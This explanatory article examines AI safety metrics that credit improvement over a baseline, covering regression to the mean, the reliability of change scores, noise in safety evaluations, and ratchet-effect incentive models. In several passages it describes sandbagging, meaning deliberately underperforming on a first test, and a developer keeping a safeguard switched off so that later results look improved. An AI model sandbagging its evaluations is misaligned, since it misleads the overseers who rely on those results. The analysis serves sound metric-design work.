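# Safety metrics that reward improvement: weak baselines, regression to the mean and gaming

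## What improvement-based safety metrics are and why people use them

A safety metric for artificial intelligence (AI) is a number or grade that sums up how safely an AI model behaves, or how well the company behind it manages the dangers of its products. For many of these metrics, testers send a model requests that it should refuse, such as requests for help with a weapon or a fraud, and calculate the percentage of responses that break the rules. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 standard test sets, known as benchmarks, and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail percentages of this kind. Buyers, regulators and developers can use the results to choose, approve or release models.

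A *level metric* measures how safe a model or developer is now, against a fixed standard. A *trajectory-based metric*, or *improvement metric*, measures how much a model or developer has improved relative to a *baseline*, an earlier or outside result used for comparison. For example, a developer reports a level when it says its model gave harmful responses to 2% of test requests. If it says only that harmful responses have halved since last year, it is reporting an improvement, and readers can't work out the level from that statement alone.

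Kane and Staiger's *The Promise and Pitfalls of Using Imprecise School Accountability Measures* describes three measures that US states used to rate schools: the average test score in a grade, the change in that average from one year's class to the next, and the gain that the same pupils make over a year. The third is close to a *value-added model*, a statistical model that rates a school or teacher by comparing pupils' scores with what their earlier scores predict. Comparisons between successive AI models often resemble the second measure, because the new model may be a different system from its predecessor, much as this year's fourth grade has different children from last year's.

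### An invented example

Suppose that two developers, A and B, run the same safety test twice, a year apart. All the numbers are invented.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful responses at the baseline | 40% | 4% |
| Harmful responses now | 10% | 2% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 30 | 2 |
| Relative reduction | 75% | 50% |
| Harmful responses per 1,000 requests now | 100 | 20 |

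A wins on both percentage points and relative reduction, yet A's model still fails five times as often as B's. B could not have won on percentage points, because a developer who starts at 4% can remove at most four points. Relative reduction avoids that limit, and it does not always favour the developer with the higher starting failure rate. A developer who went from 1% to 0.1% would beat A with a 90% cut. The result also depends on whether the scorer counts failures or safe responses. If the scorer counts safe responses, A's rise from 60% to 90% is a 50% increase, and B's rise from 96% to 98% is an increase of about 2%.

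If each model receives a million such requests a year, A's improvement prevents 300,000 harmful responses and B's prevents 20,000. Those figures are useful to a reader who wants to know whose safety team achieved more last year. But a hospital choosing a chatbot needs the current rates, which are 100 harmful responses per 1,000 risky requests for A and 20 for B. Most of the trouble with improvement metrics starts when people use them to make decisions that depend on present safety.

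### Four baselines

An improvement figure depends on its baseline as much as on the model. AI evaluators can use the developer's past result, a rival's model, the state of the world at an earlier date, or the same model without its safeguards as the baseline.

In the example of A and B, the baseline is the developer's own past result. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) cites a case in which the UK's AI Security Institute assessed an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the developer Anthropic, against the earlier version. A *frozen baseline* stays the same for all later comparisons, while a *rolling baseline* is replaced at each round with a newer result, such as the previous model's. If A's next model produces harmful responses 8% of the time, A has cut its rate by 80% against the frozen baseline of 40% but by 20% against the rolling baseline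 of 10%. A rolling baseline can also hide a slow decline in safety. If the failure rate rises by a tenth with every release, each model looks almost unchanged from the last, but after eight releases the rate has more than doubled.

When the baseline is a rival's model, the score depends on somebody else's work. The grading scheme in *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, combines this kind of baseline with a level metric. The top grade, Excellent, depends only on the level and requires that no more than 0.1% of responses violate the rules. The four lower grades depend on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference system. A ratio of 0.5 or less earns Very Good, up to 1.5 earns Good, up to 3 earns Fair, and 3 or more earns Poor. The reference is the worse score of the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download. MLCommons expects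 it to improve over time, which makes it a rolling baseline. Against a reference of 4%, developer A would receive Fair and developer B Very Good. If the reference later fell to 1%, A would drop to Poor and B to Fair, although neither had changed anything. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) instead uses rivals to decide how much testing a downloadable model needs. A release that surpasses the best closed models warrants the most intensive checks, and one well below them warrants only light checks.

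Companies that assess how much danger a new model adds often compare it with the state of the world at an earlier date. *Marginal risk* is the risk a model adds relative to a stated baseline, as opposed to the total risk. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, reports in *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed a model's risk before safeguards. This measure rewards a developer for adding little risk rather than for reducing it. But like an improvement metric, it is a distance from a baseline, so a more dangerous baseline makes any new model look better.

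Finally, an evaluator can test one model twice, with and without its safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the standard terms from safety engineering, in which *inherent risk* is the level before any protective measures and *residual risk* is what remains after them. The difference is a fair measure of how much the safeguards do, but it doesn't show how safe the product is. Suppose a model would produce harmful responses 80% of the time without a filter, and the filter blocks nine in ten of them. The product still gives harmful responses 8% of the time. A model with a raw rate of 4% and a filter that blocks only half gives them 2% of the time, so it is safer even though its filter is less effective.

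Models can start from very different baselines. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), which scores models from 0 to 1, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 both score a perfect 1.00, entirely because moderation software blocked every attack before it reached the model. An evaluator who credits safeguards would accept those scores, but they give no information about how the underlying models behave. Neither model can improve on its past score on this test, while Mistral Large, at 0.17, could still gain up to 0.83.

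### The case for crediting improvement

The most developed argument for improvement metrics comes from education. Harris and Liu (2018), in *What Gets Measured Gets Done*, argue that school accountability measures should focus on what educators can control. Families, communities and teachers all affect a child's test score, and children arrive at school with very different levels of preparation. Rating schools by average score therefore credits them for their intake and penalises those that take the pupils most in need, a problem that Harris and Liu call "starting gate inequality". Such ratings may also lead teachers to avoid needy schools, lose motivation, or drop an effective new programme because the average has barely moved. Value-added models reduce the problem by accounting for pupils' earlier scores.

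For AI developers, the equivalent of intake is computing power and general ability. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with a model's general capability. Scores on MT-Bench, a test of how well responses match human preferences, had a correlation of about 79% with capability and about 80% with the computing power used in training. A company with a bigger budget could therefore score higher on such a benchmark without doing any safety work.

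Other safety tests are much less closely tied to capability. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's standing on a popular capability ranking and its safety. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) shows that the correlation can depend on how the safety score is calculated. On R-Judge, where models have to spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents at work, scores that average success on harmless and unsafe records had a correlation of 0.71 with a test of general knowledge. Scores for recognising harmless records alone had a correlation of 0.16. The argument from inherited advantage is therefore strong for some level metrics and weak for others, so evaluators have to check each metric.

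Subtracting the starting score does not remove the whole advantage either. If a benchmark mostly tracks capability, a developer's score will also improve as its models become more capable. Ren and colleagues use the term "safetywashing" for presenting such capability gains as safety gains.

Rewarding improvement can also motivate developers who are far from meeting a fixed standard. Suppose a government agency buys only from developers whose models fail less than 1% of the time. Developer A, whose model fails 40% of the time, has no hope of qualifying this year, so it gains nothing from reducing its failure rate to 10%, even though that would prevent more harm than anything Developer B could do. Paying for progress gives A a reason to make that improvement. California acted on similar reasoning with its schools. It judged them by whether they had met an annual growth target, which Kane and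 Staiger note was somewhat higher for schools with poor baselines, and it spent nearly $700 million on financial incentives in 2001.

Improvement metrics are also practical, because people can often measure a difference when they cannot measure a total. Aviation and nuclear power have absolute standards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* cites an American rule that failures which would prevent safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model. According to Williams and colleagues, this is because catastrophes are rare and depend on context, and there is little evidence from which to estimate them. They add that a comparison can still be meaningful when the absolute probabilities are uncertain. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *MARIA* about replacing an existing process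 with an AI system, where the correct answers needed to judge either one may be unknowable, too expensive to obtain or years away. Relative standards are also used outside AI, as in the European transport regulation principle that a new system must be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

Comparison can also cancel errors that both measurements share. The automatic evaluator in *AILuminate* tends to flag too many responses as violations, for both the reference system and the system under test, so much of the bias drops out when MLCommons divides one rate by the other. Chance errors in two separate tests are not shared and do not cancel. Kane and Staiger warn that although improvement seems a fair way to compare schools, it is much harder to measure reliably than the level of performance.

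Level metrics have flaws unrelated to inherited advantage. On R-Judge's official scoring formula, a program that always answered "unsafe" without reading anything would score 0.690, which Wang and colleagues found was higher than the scores of five of the 21 real models they tested. Switching to an improvement metric would not help, because it would measure change in the same flawed score. Yu and colleagues make the same point about proxies, noting that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm.

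### Three faults, and two kinds of weak baseline

Improvement metrics also have three faults. First, they can reward a weak start, as the comparison of A and B shows. Second, they can count noise as progress. Part of any test score is *transitory variation*, which comes from chance or one-off events, such as an unusually hard batch of test requests, and does not persist. An unusually bad or good measurement therefore tends to be followed by a more ordinary one even when nothing has really changed, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*. If bad luck pushed A's first result up to 40%, part of the later fall would have happened without any work by A. AI evaluators seldom check for this. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles on AI benchmarks in which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

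The remaining problem is that anyone who earns credit for improvement has a motive to manipulate the baseline. A person, a company or an AI model can do this by *sandbagging*, which means deliberately performing below one's ability on a test. With a rolling baseline, the motive returns every round because a good result today raises tomorrow's target. Economists call the resulting habit of holding back the *ratchet effect*.

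A baseline may therefore be weak by circumstance or by design. A new company with three safety researchers, or an established one that drew a hard set of test requests, may start at 40% without choosing to. Another company may start there deliberately, by keeping a finished filter switched off until after the first test or by picking its worst early version as the point of comparison. The two cases look identical in a table of results but need different remedies. Repeated testing can expose bad luck, but it doesn't help if the filter stays off. An outside audit might find the filter, but it would be the wrong response to a developer that merely began late. A careless competitor can also lower the baseline for everyone, even if no developer has manipulated its own results.

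Statistical and economic theory predicts when these faults should appear, and controlled experiments with workers and AI models test whether they do. Evidence of what happened when real money and jobs depended on improvement comes from school records, *ESG ratings* (grades for a company's or fund's environmental, social and governance record or risks) and carbon credits, which pay for emissions below an estimated baseline. Schools and companies are not AI models, so their history can show that a fault occurs under real stakes, but not how common it is among AI developers. Evidence on that comes from outside safety ratings, the developers' own safety policies, and *system cards*, the documents in which a developer reports a model's test results and safeguards. Possible repairs include an *absolute floor*, a minimum level that a developer must meet before any improvement earns credit.

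## Statistical theory: how noise produces apparent improvement

An improvement metric subtracts one measurement from another, and both contain error. Classical test theory, which psychologists developed for exams, writes each score as

observed score = true level + error

A model's true level is its average score over endless repetitions of the test, and the error averages zero. The *reliability* of a set of scores is the share of their variance (a measure of spread) that comes from differences in true level. It ranges from 0, when all the differences between models' scores are error, to 1, when they are all real.

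Williams and Zimmerman point out in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?* (1996) that a test's reliability depends on the group being tested as well as on the test itself. A safety test may be reliable across fifty models of widely varying quality but unreliable across the best five, because those five differ so little.

### Regression to the mean

Take a group of models whose true levels stay the same between two tests. A model with an unusually low first score may be bad, unlucky or both. Bad luck is more common among low scorers than in the group as a whole, so the best estimate of such a model's true level lies between its score and the group's mean:

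expected true level = reliability × first score + (1 − reliability) × mean

The error in the second test averages zero, so this is also the expected second score. Subtracting the first score gives the expected gain when nothing has changed:

expected gain = (1 − reliability) × (mean − first score)

The formula is exact when true levels and errors follow bell curves, and otherwise it is the best straight-line estimate. Suppose models average 90 safe responses per 100 and reliability is 0.7. A model that scores 80 should gain 3 points on the second test, and one that scores 95 should lose 1.5. These gains and losses cancel across the whole group, so noise does not make the industry as a whole look safer, but it does shift credit for improvement towards those who scored worst at first.

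A programme that selects the lowest scorers for help will therefore seem to work even if it does nothing. *The Central Role of Noise in Evaluating Interventions that Use Test Scores* (Chay, McEwan and Urquiola, 2003) gives this explanation for part of the rise in results at Chilean schools that the government had picked for their low scores.

Noise also makes successive changes in a score negatively correlated. Suppose that a model's true level never changes and that three tests have independent errors e1, e2 and e3, each with variance v. The first change is e2 − e1 and the next is e3 − e2, and each has a variance of 2v. Both contain e2, but with opposite signs, so their covariance is −v and their correlation is −v/2v, or −0.5. For example, a lucky second test produces a rise and then a fall. Kane and Staiger contrast this with lasting improvements, which give a correlation of 0, and they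 estimate how much of the change in school scores is transitory from where the observed correlation falls between the two values. A scheme that rewards rises but doesn't penalize falls will reward many rises that are only rebounds from an unlucky test.

### Ten identical models

Suppose ten developers each submit a model with exactly a 10% chance of failing on any prompt, and testers send each model 200 prompts. The *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true failure rate and n is the number of prompts. Here it is √(0.1 × 0.9 / 200), or about 2.1 percentage points.

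The highest of ten values drawn from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the worst-looking model will show a failure rate of about 13.3%. On a retest its luck will be average and it will show about 10%, so its developer can report a reduction of about a quarter without having changed the model. The best-looking model will first show just under 7%, and its failure rate will seem to rise by nearly half on the retest.

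The models in this example return all the way to the mean because they are identical, so the reliability is zero. Real models differ, and if their true failure rates had a standard deviation of 2 points around 10%, reliability would be about 0.47, and a model that first showed 15% would fall to a little over 12% by chance alone. With 2,000 prompts per model, reliability would rise to about 0.9 and the expected fall would shrink to half a point.

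Small tests also miss real progress. If a developer halves its true failure rate from 10% to 5%, separate 200-prompt tests before and after the change will show a fall that is statistically significant at the usual 5% level only about half the time.

A developer could produce the false improvement deliberately by testing ten equivalent early versions and naming the worst as its baseline. The same arithmetic applies to publishing only the best result, which Messing (2026) analyses in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*. The expected boost from picking the best of K equal variants is the average maximum of K draws from a standard bell curve, multiplied by the standard deviation of the noise. Messing applies this to Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, because its operators let Meta test 27 private variants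 there before launching Llama 4. With a median of 163 matches per model, publishing only the best of 27 equal variants would add about 45 points on the site's rating scale, enough to reverse the order of neighbouring models. With 3,464 votes per model, the boost from noise in human voting would be only about 10 points.

### The reliability of a change score

Anyone who ranks developers by improvement needs a reliable change score, and two reliable tests do not guarantee one. Suppose that both tests have the same variance v and the same reliability, and that their results have a correlation of r across models. If the errors are independent, r comes entirely from the true levels. The observed changes then have a variance of 2v(1 − r), and the true changes have a variance of 2v(reliability − r). Dividing the second quantity by the first gives

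reliability of the change = (reliability − r) / (1 − r)

With a reliability of 0.9 and r = 0.8, the result is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Error makes up a tenth of the variance in each score, but half of the variance in the change. Subtracting one score from the other removes most of the stable differences between models, which both scores share, but keeps the errors from both. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* adds that a good test of a stable quality is designed to produce this high correlation between successive results.

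Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, concluded that researchers should rarely use change scores. They objected that raw gains depend systematically on random error and tend to show "a spurious advantage for persons low on X", the first test. They recommended comparing two treatments by their final scores, while allowing for earlier ones. They recommended identifying unusually fast learners by looking for people who finish above the level that all the earlier information predicts, but warned that even those people may have been lucky. They accepted the difference between two group averages as the best estimate of average change.

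David Rogosa and John Willett defended change scores in 1983. Willett's summary, in the Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*, describes their article as an algebraic argument and a worked example against the "standard myth" that difference scores are always unreliable. The formula above shows that a change score can be reliable when developers improve by very different amounts, because their ranking on the second test then has little to do with their ranking on the first. With the same test reliability of 0.9 but r = 0.2, the reliability of the change is 0.875.

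Williams and Zimmerman strengthened the defence by showing that the textbook formula assumes an unfavourable case, in which scores are equally spread out on both tests. An effective treatment often changes the spread. In an extreme example, where the second set of scores varies ten times as widely as the first and the two reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.9, the change has a reliability of 0.89. The spread could also widen among AI models, making their changes more reliable, if they all began with nearly the same failure rate and only some developers then fixed the problem.

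Cronbach and Furby's objection to change scores holds for prizes for the most improved when most participants improve by similar amounts, and for any participant whom an evaluator singles out for a poor first score. Change scores are reliable, as Rogosa and Willett argue, when true improvements vary widely. A change score is also an unbiased estimate of one developer's progress if nobody used the first result to choose the developer or the baseline. But even a measure that is reliable overall can overstate the progress of the developer with the worst starting score, because part of that score is probably bad luck.

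Change scores can have low reliability even when everyone has improved. *Beyond classical metrics* notes that even a perfect measure can give change scores a reliability close to zero if everyone changes by the same amount. If every developer cut its failure rate from 10% to 5%, a large enough test would clearly show the improvement, but a ranking of developers by improvement would be random. Similarly, *The reliability paradox* found that psychology tasks with robust average effects can be poor at measuring differences between individuals, because researchers favour tasks on which people vary little.

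### Scales and ceilings

Even without noise, the developer that "improved most" depends on the scale. The invented developers in this table each win on one measure.

| | Developer C | Developer D | Developer E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate before | 80% | 95% | 4% |
| Failure rate after | 30% | 50% | 1% |
| Fall in percentage points | 50 | 45 | 3 |
| Relative reduction | 63% | 47% | 75% |
| Fall in log odds | 2.2 | 2.9 | 1.4 |

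The odds of failure are the number of failures for each safe response, and the log odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. D's odds fell by a factor of 19, from 19 to 1, which is a larger factor than for C or E. Statisticians often use log odds because, unlike percentages, they are not bounded by 0 and 100. But the right scale for safety depends on the question. Percentage points show how many harmful responses a developer prevented per thousand requests, while the relative reduction shows how much of the earlier risk it removed. An evaluator has to choose the scale before seeing the results, because otherwise they could choose whichever one makes a preferred model look most improved.

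The scale also changes which models are most affected by noise. On a test of 200 prompts, a model with a true failure rate of 10% has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of its rate. At a true rate of 1%, the standard error falls to 0.7 points but is 70% of the rate. Relative reductions among very safe models can therefore vary widely even when their measured failure rates barely change.

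A ceiling on scores can hide improvement. Suppose a developer reduces its model's true failure rate from 0.5% to 0.05%. On a test of 200 prompts, the older model has a 37% chance of showing no failures, in which case the newer model cannot score better. Log odds do not help, because they are undefined when there are no failures.

Weak starters may also have easier improvements left to make. Cronbach and Furby describe studies of motor skills in which quick learners understood the task within a few trials, so only slower learners could make later gains from understanding it. Similarly, a developer without a content filter can make a large, real improvement by installing one that its rivals already use. This gain isn't noise, so more testing won't make it disappear, but it is poor evidence that the developer is better at safety work than its rivals.

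### Lord's paradox

One apparent remedy for unequal starts is to compare only developers with the same first score. The psychometrician Frederic Lord gave similar advice in *Elementary Models for Measuring Change* (1962), recommending that anyone looking for causes of weight gain hold initial weight constant. In 1967 he published a puzzle in which this method and simple subtraction give opposite answers.

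A university wants to know whether its dining-hall food affects men and women differently. Individual students gain or lose weight over the year, but the average weight of each group is the same in June as in September. Two statisticians analyse the data without arithmetical mistakes and reach different conclusions. The first subtracts the September weights from the June weights and finds no effect on either group. The second compares men and women who started at the same weight, finds that the men ended heavier, and concludes that the food affected the two groups differently.

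The same thing can happen with AI developers. Suppose that established companies average a 10% failure rate both before and after a new regulation, and start-ups average 30% both times. Subtracting one average from the other shows no improvement in either group. Within each group, however, a developer that begins 10 points from the group's average typically ends 5 points from it. If an established company and a start-up both had a 20% failure rate before the regulation, the established company should finish at 15% and the start-up at 25%. In a value-added model, start-ups could therefore appear to have done 10 points worse.

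If noise is the only reason that scores move towards the group averages, the subtraction is right. In that case, the two companies were never equally safe, because the established company scored 20% through bad luck and the start-up scored 20% through good luck. Cronbach and Furby, following Lord, advise moving each first score towards the average of its own group before comparing the companies. That gives true starting levels of 15% for the established company and 25% for the start-up, and the 10-point difference disappears.

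But if the first scores were accurate and the true levels moved, there is no error to correct. The answer then depends on what would have happened to each group without the regulation, which two rounds of scores can't show. Cronbach and Furby quote Lord's conclusion that no "logical or statistical procedure" can be relied on to allow for such uncontrolled differences between groups. If a regulator could assign the rule at random, the groups would start out equal on average and the two methods would tend to agree, but developers aren't randomly assigned to be start-ups.

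### How noisy are AI safety evaluations?

The formulas show the effects of a given level of reliability, but only repeated measurement can show how reliable AI safety tests are. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) urged AI researchers to apply standard statistical methods to their evaluations, and later studies have measured several kinds of noise separately.

A model can answer the same question differently each time. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful prompts to four small models, 20 times each, and had an AI judge grade the responses. Larsen varied the random seed and the temperature, a setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of words. Depending on the model, the grade varied for 18% to 28% of prompts. At a temperature of zero, which should remove most of the chance, it still varied for 5% to 12%. The judge caused some of this variation.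 For one model, it gave different grades to identical responses on 9 of the 154 prompts where Larsen could check.

The total score is more stable than these figures suggest, because changes on individual prompts largely cancel out. Even if the results on a quarter of the 876 prompts were as random as coin tosses, the overall failure rate would have a standard error of less than one percentage point. With the same share of random results on a 200-prompt test, it would be nearly two points. Larsen's models had 7 to 12 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Much larger models may be more or less consistent.

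Repeating the same prompts doesn't measure the noise that comes from choosing them. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Sida Wang, 2025) separated this noise from the variation in a model's answers, using tests of abilities such as mathematics and coding. When two models answered the same questions, variation in their answers usually added more noise than the choice of questions did. On HumanEval, a coding test with 164 questions, two models that each solve about half would need to differ by 11 percentage points to be statistically distinguishable if their results were treated as separate samples. Comparing them question by question and averaging several answers to each reduces that to between 2 and 4 points. A developer who wants to show improvement can therefore measure it much more precisely by running the old and new models on the same prompts, though safety tests may not behave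 exactly like coding tests.

Judges can matter more than either source. Messing used three AI models to judge 141 responses to demonstration prompts from *AILuminate*. Differences related to the judges accounted for 73% of the variance in the estimated average score, while the wording of the instructions accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

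In an improvement metric, a judge's strictness largely cancels if the same judge scores both results, as it does in *AILuminate*'s ratios. But if the developer replaces the judge between tests, the difference in strictness appears as a change in safety. A judge may also be harsher on one model than on another. That difference would not cancel even if the judge stayed the same, and Messing's analysis does not measure it.

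Changes in the format of a test can produce even larger false improvements. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, compared multiple-choice and open-ended versions of the same questions. On a test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, models scored 19.6 points better in the open-ended version. On a test of social bias, the difference was 4.8 points. The two versions used different scoring methods, so the gaps reflect both the question format and the scoring. A developer who switched from the multiple-choice to the open-ended version between releases could report a large improvement on the sycophancy test even if the model had not changed.

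No single correction would fix this for every model. Gringras also tested six leading models in a system that splits each task among several copies of the model and combines their answers. On the same sycophancy questions, the system lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

Some safety scores do mostly reflect the model under test. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) examined a set-up in which one AI model probes another and a third grades the conversation. For a score of "concerning" behaviour, it measured, on a scale from 0 to 1, how much of the variation each of the three models explained after allowing for the others. Among models with their safety training intact, the figure was 0.81 for the model under test and no more than 0.16 for either the probing model or the judge. When the study added models whose refusals had been disabled, the figure for the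 model under test fell to 0.20, though it was still the largest of the three. A score for "admirable" behaviour showed no such clear pattern. Evaluators therefore have to measure reliability separately for each score and each group of models.

Gringras estimated the reliability of a single score that combined four safety benchmarks across the six models. It was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. At 0.251, a model that scored 10 points below average would be expected to gain about 7.5 points on a comparable set of tests with no change in its behaviour. The expected gain would be 1.2 points at a reliability of 0.879 and the full 10 points at 0.

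## Incentive theory: when paying for improvement invites a weak start

Chance favours weak starters even when nobody intends it. Whether a developer would choose a weak start depends on how the first result affects its total pay. Suppose a government agency tests a developer's model every year. It pays b dollars for each point by which the safety score rises and charges b dollars for each point by which it falls. If the first score is x0 and the next three are x1, x2 and x3, the developer receives

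b(x1 − x0) + b(x2 − x1) + b(x3 − x2) = b(x3 − x0)

The scores in the middle cancel because each is added once and subtracted once, which makes this a telescoping sum. If b is $10,000 and the score is the number of safe responses per 100, a developer that goes from 60 to 90 earns $300,000, whatever its scores in between.

When the developer has no influence over the first score, x0, subtracting it doesn't change which choice earns the developer the most. Each extra point on the final score is worth $10,000, just as it would be if the agency paid for the final score alone. The agency also avoids paying for safety that existed before the scheme began. But if the developer controls x0 and earns nothing for it, every point it takes off the first score adds $10,000 to its total. By starting at 50 instead of 60, it would earn $400,000 instead of $300,000 for the same final model.

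The agency in this example uses a rolling baseline. If it instead froze the baseline at x0 and paid each year for the full improvement since then, the three-year total would be b(x1 + x2 + x3 − 3x0). Lowering the first score by ten points would then raise the total payment by $300,000 instead of $100,000.

### The ratchet effect

A rolling baseline makes the first score less valuable to manipulate, but each later success makes the next target harder to meet. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, described the use of current performance to set future targets as an almost universal feature of economic planning. An enterprise therefore has to weigh a higher reward now against a harder target later.

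Two years are enough to show the effect. A developer scores y1 in the first year and y2 in the second, and earns b for each point above that year's target. The first target is a fixed number, T. The second is a base amount, a, plus a share λ of the first year's score. The developer values a dollar next year at δ dollars today, where δ is its *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient people and companies. Its total pay is worth

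b(y1 − T) + δb(y2 − a − λy1)

One more point in the first year adds b immediately and takes away λb a year later, which is worth δλb today, so the incentive to earn that point is b(1 − δλ). With b = $10,000 and δ = 0.9, the incentive falls from $10,000 when λ = 0 to $1,000 when λ = 1.

| Share of today's score added to next year's target (λ) | Value of one more point today |
|---|---|
| 0 | $10,000 |
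| 0.25 | $7,750 |
| 0.5 | $5,500 |
| 1 | $1,000 |

If an extra point of safety costs $6,000, the developer will pay for it when λ is 0.25 but not when λ is 0.5. Paying for the change since last year corresponds to λ = 1, which removes nine-tenths of the incentive.

The incentive is still positive, however, so a developer that has already built a better filter and can switch it on for free gains $1,000 a point by doing so. In this model the ratchet discourages costly work but gives the developer no reason to hide finished work. That changes if one result counts against the developer for several years. Suppose the first year's score earns a bonus and then serves as the frozen baseline for the next three years. One more point is then worth b(1 − δ − δ² − δ³), or about −$14,400, and the developer does better by leaving the filter off. An unpaid first test has the same problem after a single round,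 because a high score brings no bonus to offset the harder target.

Weitzman analysed a version with many periods, in which an explicit rule feeds results back into targets. The loss can be larger there because each result affects every later target. If each target moves halfway from the old target to the latest result, one more point today raises next year's target by half a point, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. With δ = 0.9 and no end date, the $10,000 incentive shrinks to about $1,800.

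CCU, a large Chilean drinks company, uses a formula of this kind to set each salesperson's monthly sales goal. Bojilov, Brahm and Poblete (2025), in *Measuring the Output Reduction due to Incentive Ratcheting in the Field*, report that the goal is 25%, 15% and 10% of sales in the previous three months, starting with the most recent, plus 50% of sales in the same month a year earlier. The weights sum to one, so every extra case sold today eventually adds a total of one case to later goals.

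Before August 2016, supervisors in about half of CCU's sales units set goals as they wished, and some raised them after good months much more than others did. The company then moved everyone to the formula. Ratcheting therefore fell for some salespeople and rose for others, and Bojilov and colleagues compared how their sales changed. Reducing ratcheting by one standard deviation raised sales by 19% on average. Going from no ratcheting to some reduced sales about twice as much as going from an average amount to a high one, so even a mild link between results and targets can reduce sales considerably. This evidence comes from one drinks company, and the same percentages needn't apply to safety work. But it shows that experienced people respond to a ratchet strongly and immediately, and school records contain signs of the same behaviour.

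### What changes when the payer can commit

Weitzman's model assumes that the planner announces a rule for revising targets and keeps to it. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983), in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect*, thought this unrealistic and studied a planner that sets new terms each year using what the previous year revealed. The planner can't see whether a factory is strong or weak. Each year it offers a bonus per unit and a fixed payment or fee, and tries to leave the factory only as much money as it needs to keep operating.

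Suppose, using their cost function, that producing y units costs a weak factory y²/2 and a strong one y²/4, and that the bonus is 10 per unit in both years. Before any fee, a strong factory earns most by producing 20 units, for a profit of 200 − 100 = 100. If it imitates a weak factory and produces only 10, it makes 100 − 25 = 75, so hiding its strength costs it 25 in the first year. In the second year, a planner who still thinks the factory may be weak can charge a fee of at most 50, because a weak factory earns no more than that. The strong factory keeps the other 50. If it had revealed its strength, the planner would have charged 100 and left it nothing. With δ = 0.9, the 50 is worth 45 in the first year, which is more than the 25 it cost to hide.

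A much stronger factory would reveal its strength. If its costs were only y²/40, honest production in the first year would be 200 units, and imitating a weak factory would cost it 902.5, more than the later gain, which would be worth 855 today. Holding back is therefore most tempting for a factory that is only somewhat better than it pretends to be. Similarly, a developer with a far safer model than its rivals may lose too much by imitating them. In the full model, the planner also adjusts the bonus, and a factory between the two extremes hides its strength some of the time.

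The planner can discourage strong factories from posing as weak ones, but doing so is expensive. Freixas and colleagues show that, under a plausible condition on costs, the planner should set the first-year bonus at least as high as it would in a one-year relationship, so that a strong factory loses more by hiding its strength. Sometimes the planner's best policy is to offer terms so harsh that a weak factory shuts down, because a strong factory then can't pass for a weak one without shutting down too.

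A planner that can make binding promises never does worse than one that can't, since it can promise what it would have done anyway. It can also promise that good results won't affect later targets, which sets λ to zero and restores the full incentive. Freixas and colleagues suggest several reasons why planners rarely do this. The promise may not be credible, a successor may ignore it, and a detailed plan for many years takes a lot of work to write, especially when new information keeps arriving. Laffont and Tirole (1988) observe that private organisations have similar difficulties, so they leave some decisions to people who can then exploit what others reveal. An AI regulator would face all of these obstacles, because it can't know what tests or models will exist in three years.

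Some employers seem to raise targets without penalising good performance. *The Ratchet Effect*, which used nine annual surveys from 2011 to 2019, found that companies raised managers' targets after good results. Yet managers who had done well expected their next target to be easier to meet, so the study rejected the ratchet hypothesis. The pattern was stronger where long-term commitments were more credible. A rising target therefore doesn't by itself show that people are holding back. It weakens the incentive only if it rises enough to take away part of a successful manager's reward.

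The content of the promise matters as much as its credibility. CCU's formula was public and written into labour contracts, but it still tied goals to past sales. Daily sales were 18% lower when a salesperson had reached 100% to 110% of the monthly goal than when they were below 80%. If an AI agency promises to keep a baseline frozen, it removes the ratchet from later tests, but it also gives the developer more to gain from failing the first test if the developer's own result sets the baseline. A target taken from an outside standard avoids both problems.

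### Progress rewards that leave the best choice unchanged

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in *reinforcement learning*, which trains an AI agent by giving it numerical rewards for its actions. An agent rewarded only for reaching a distant goal may never reach it, so designers often add smaller rewards for progress. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) shows how to add these rewards without changing the agent's best *policy*, the rule by which it chooses actions.

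The designer first assigns each situation a number, called its *potential*, which might reflect how close it is to the goal. Each step then earns a bonus:

bonus = δ × potential of the new situation − potential of the old one

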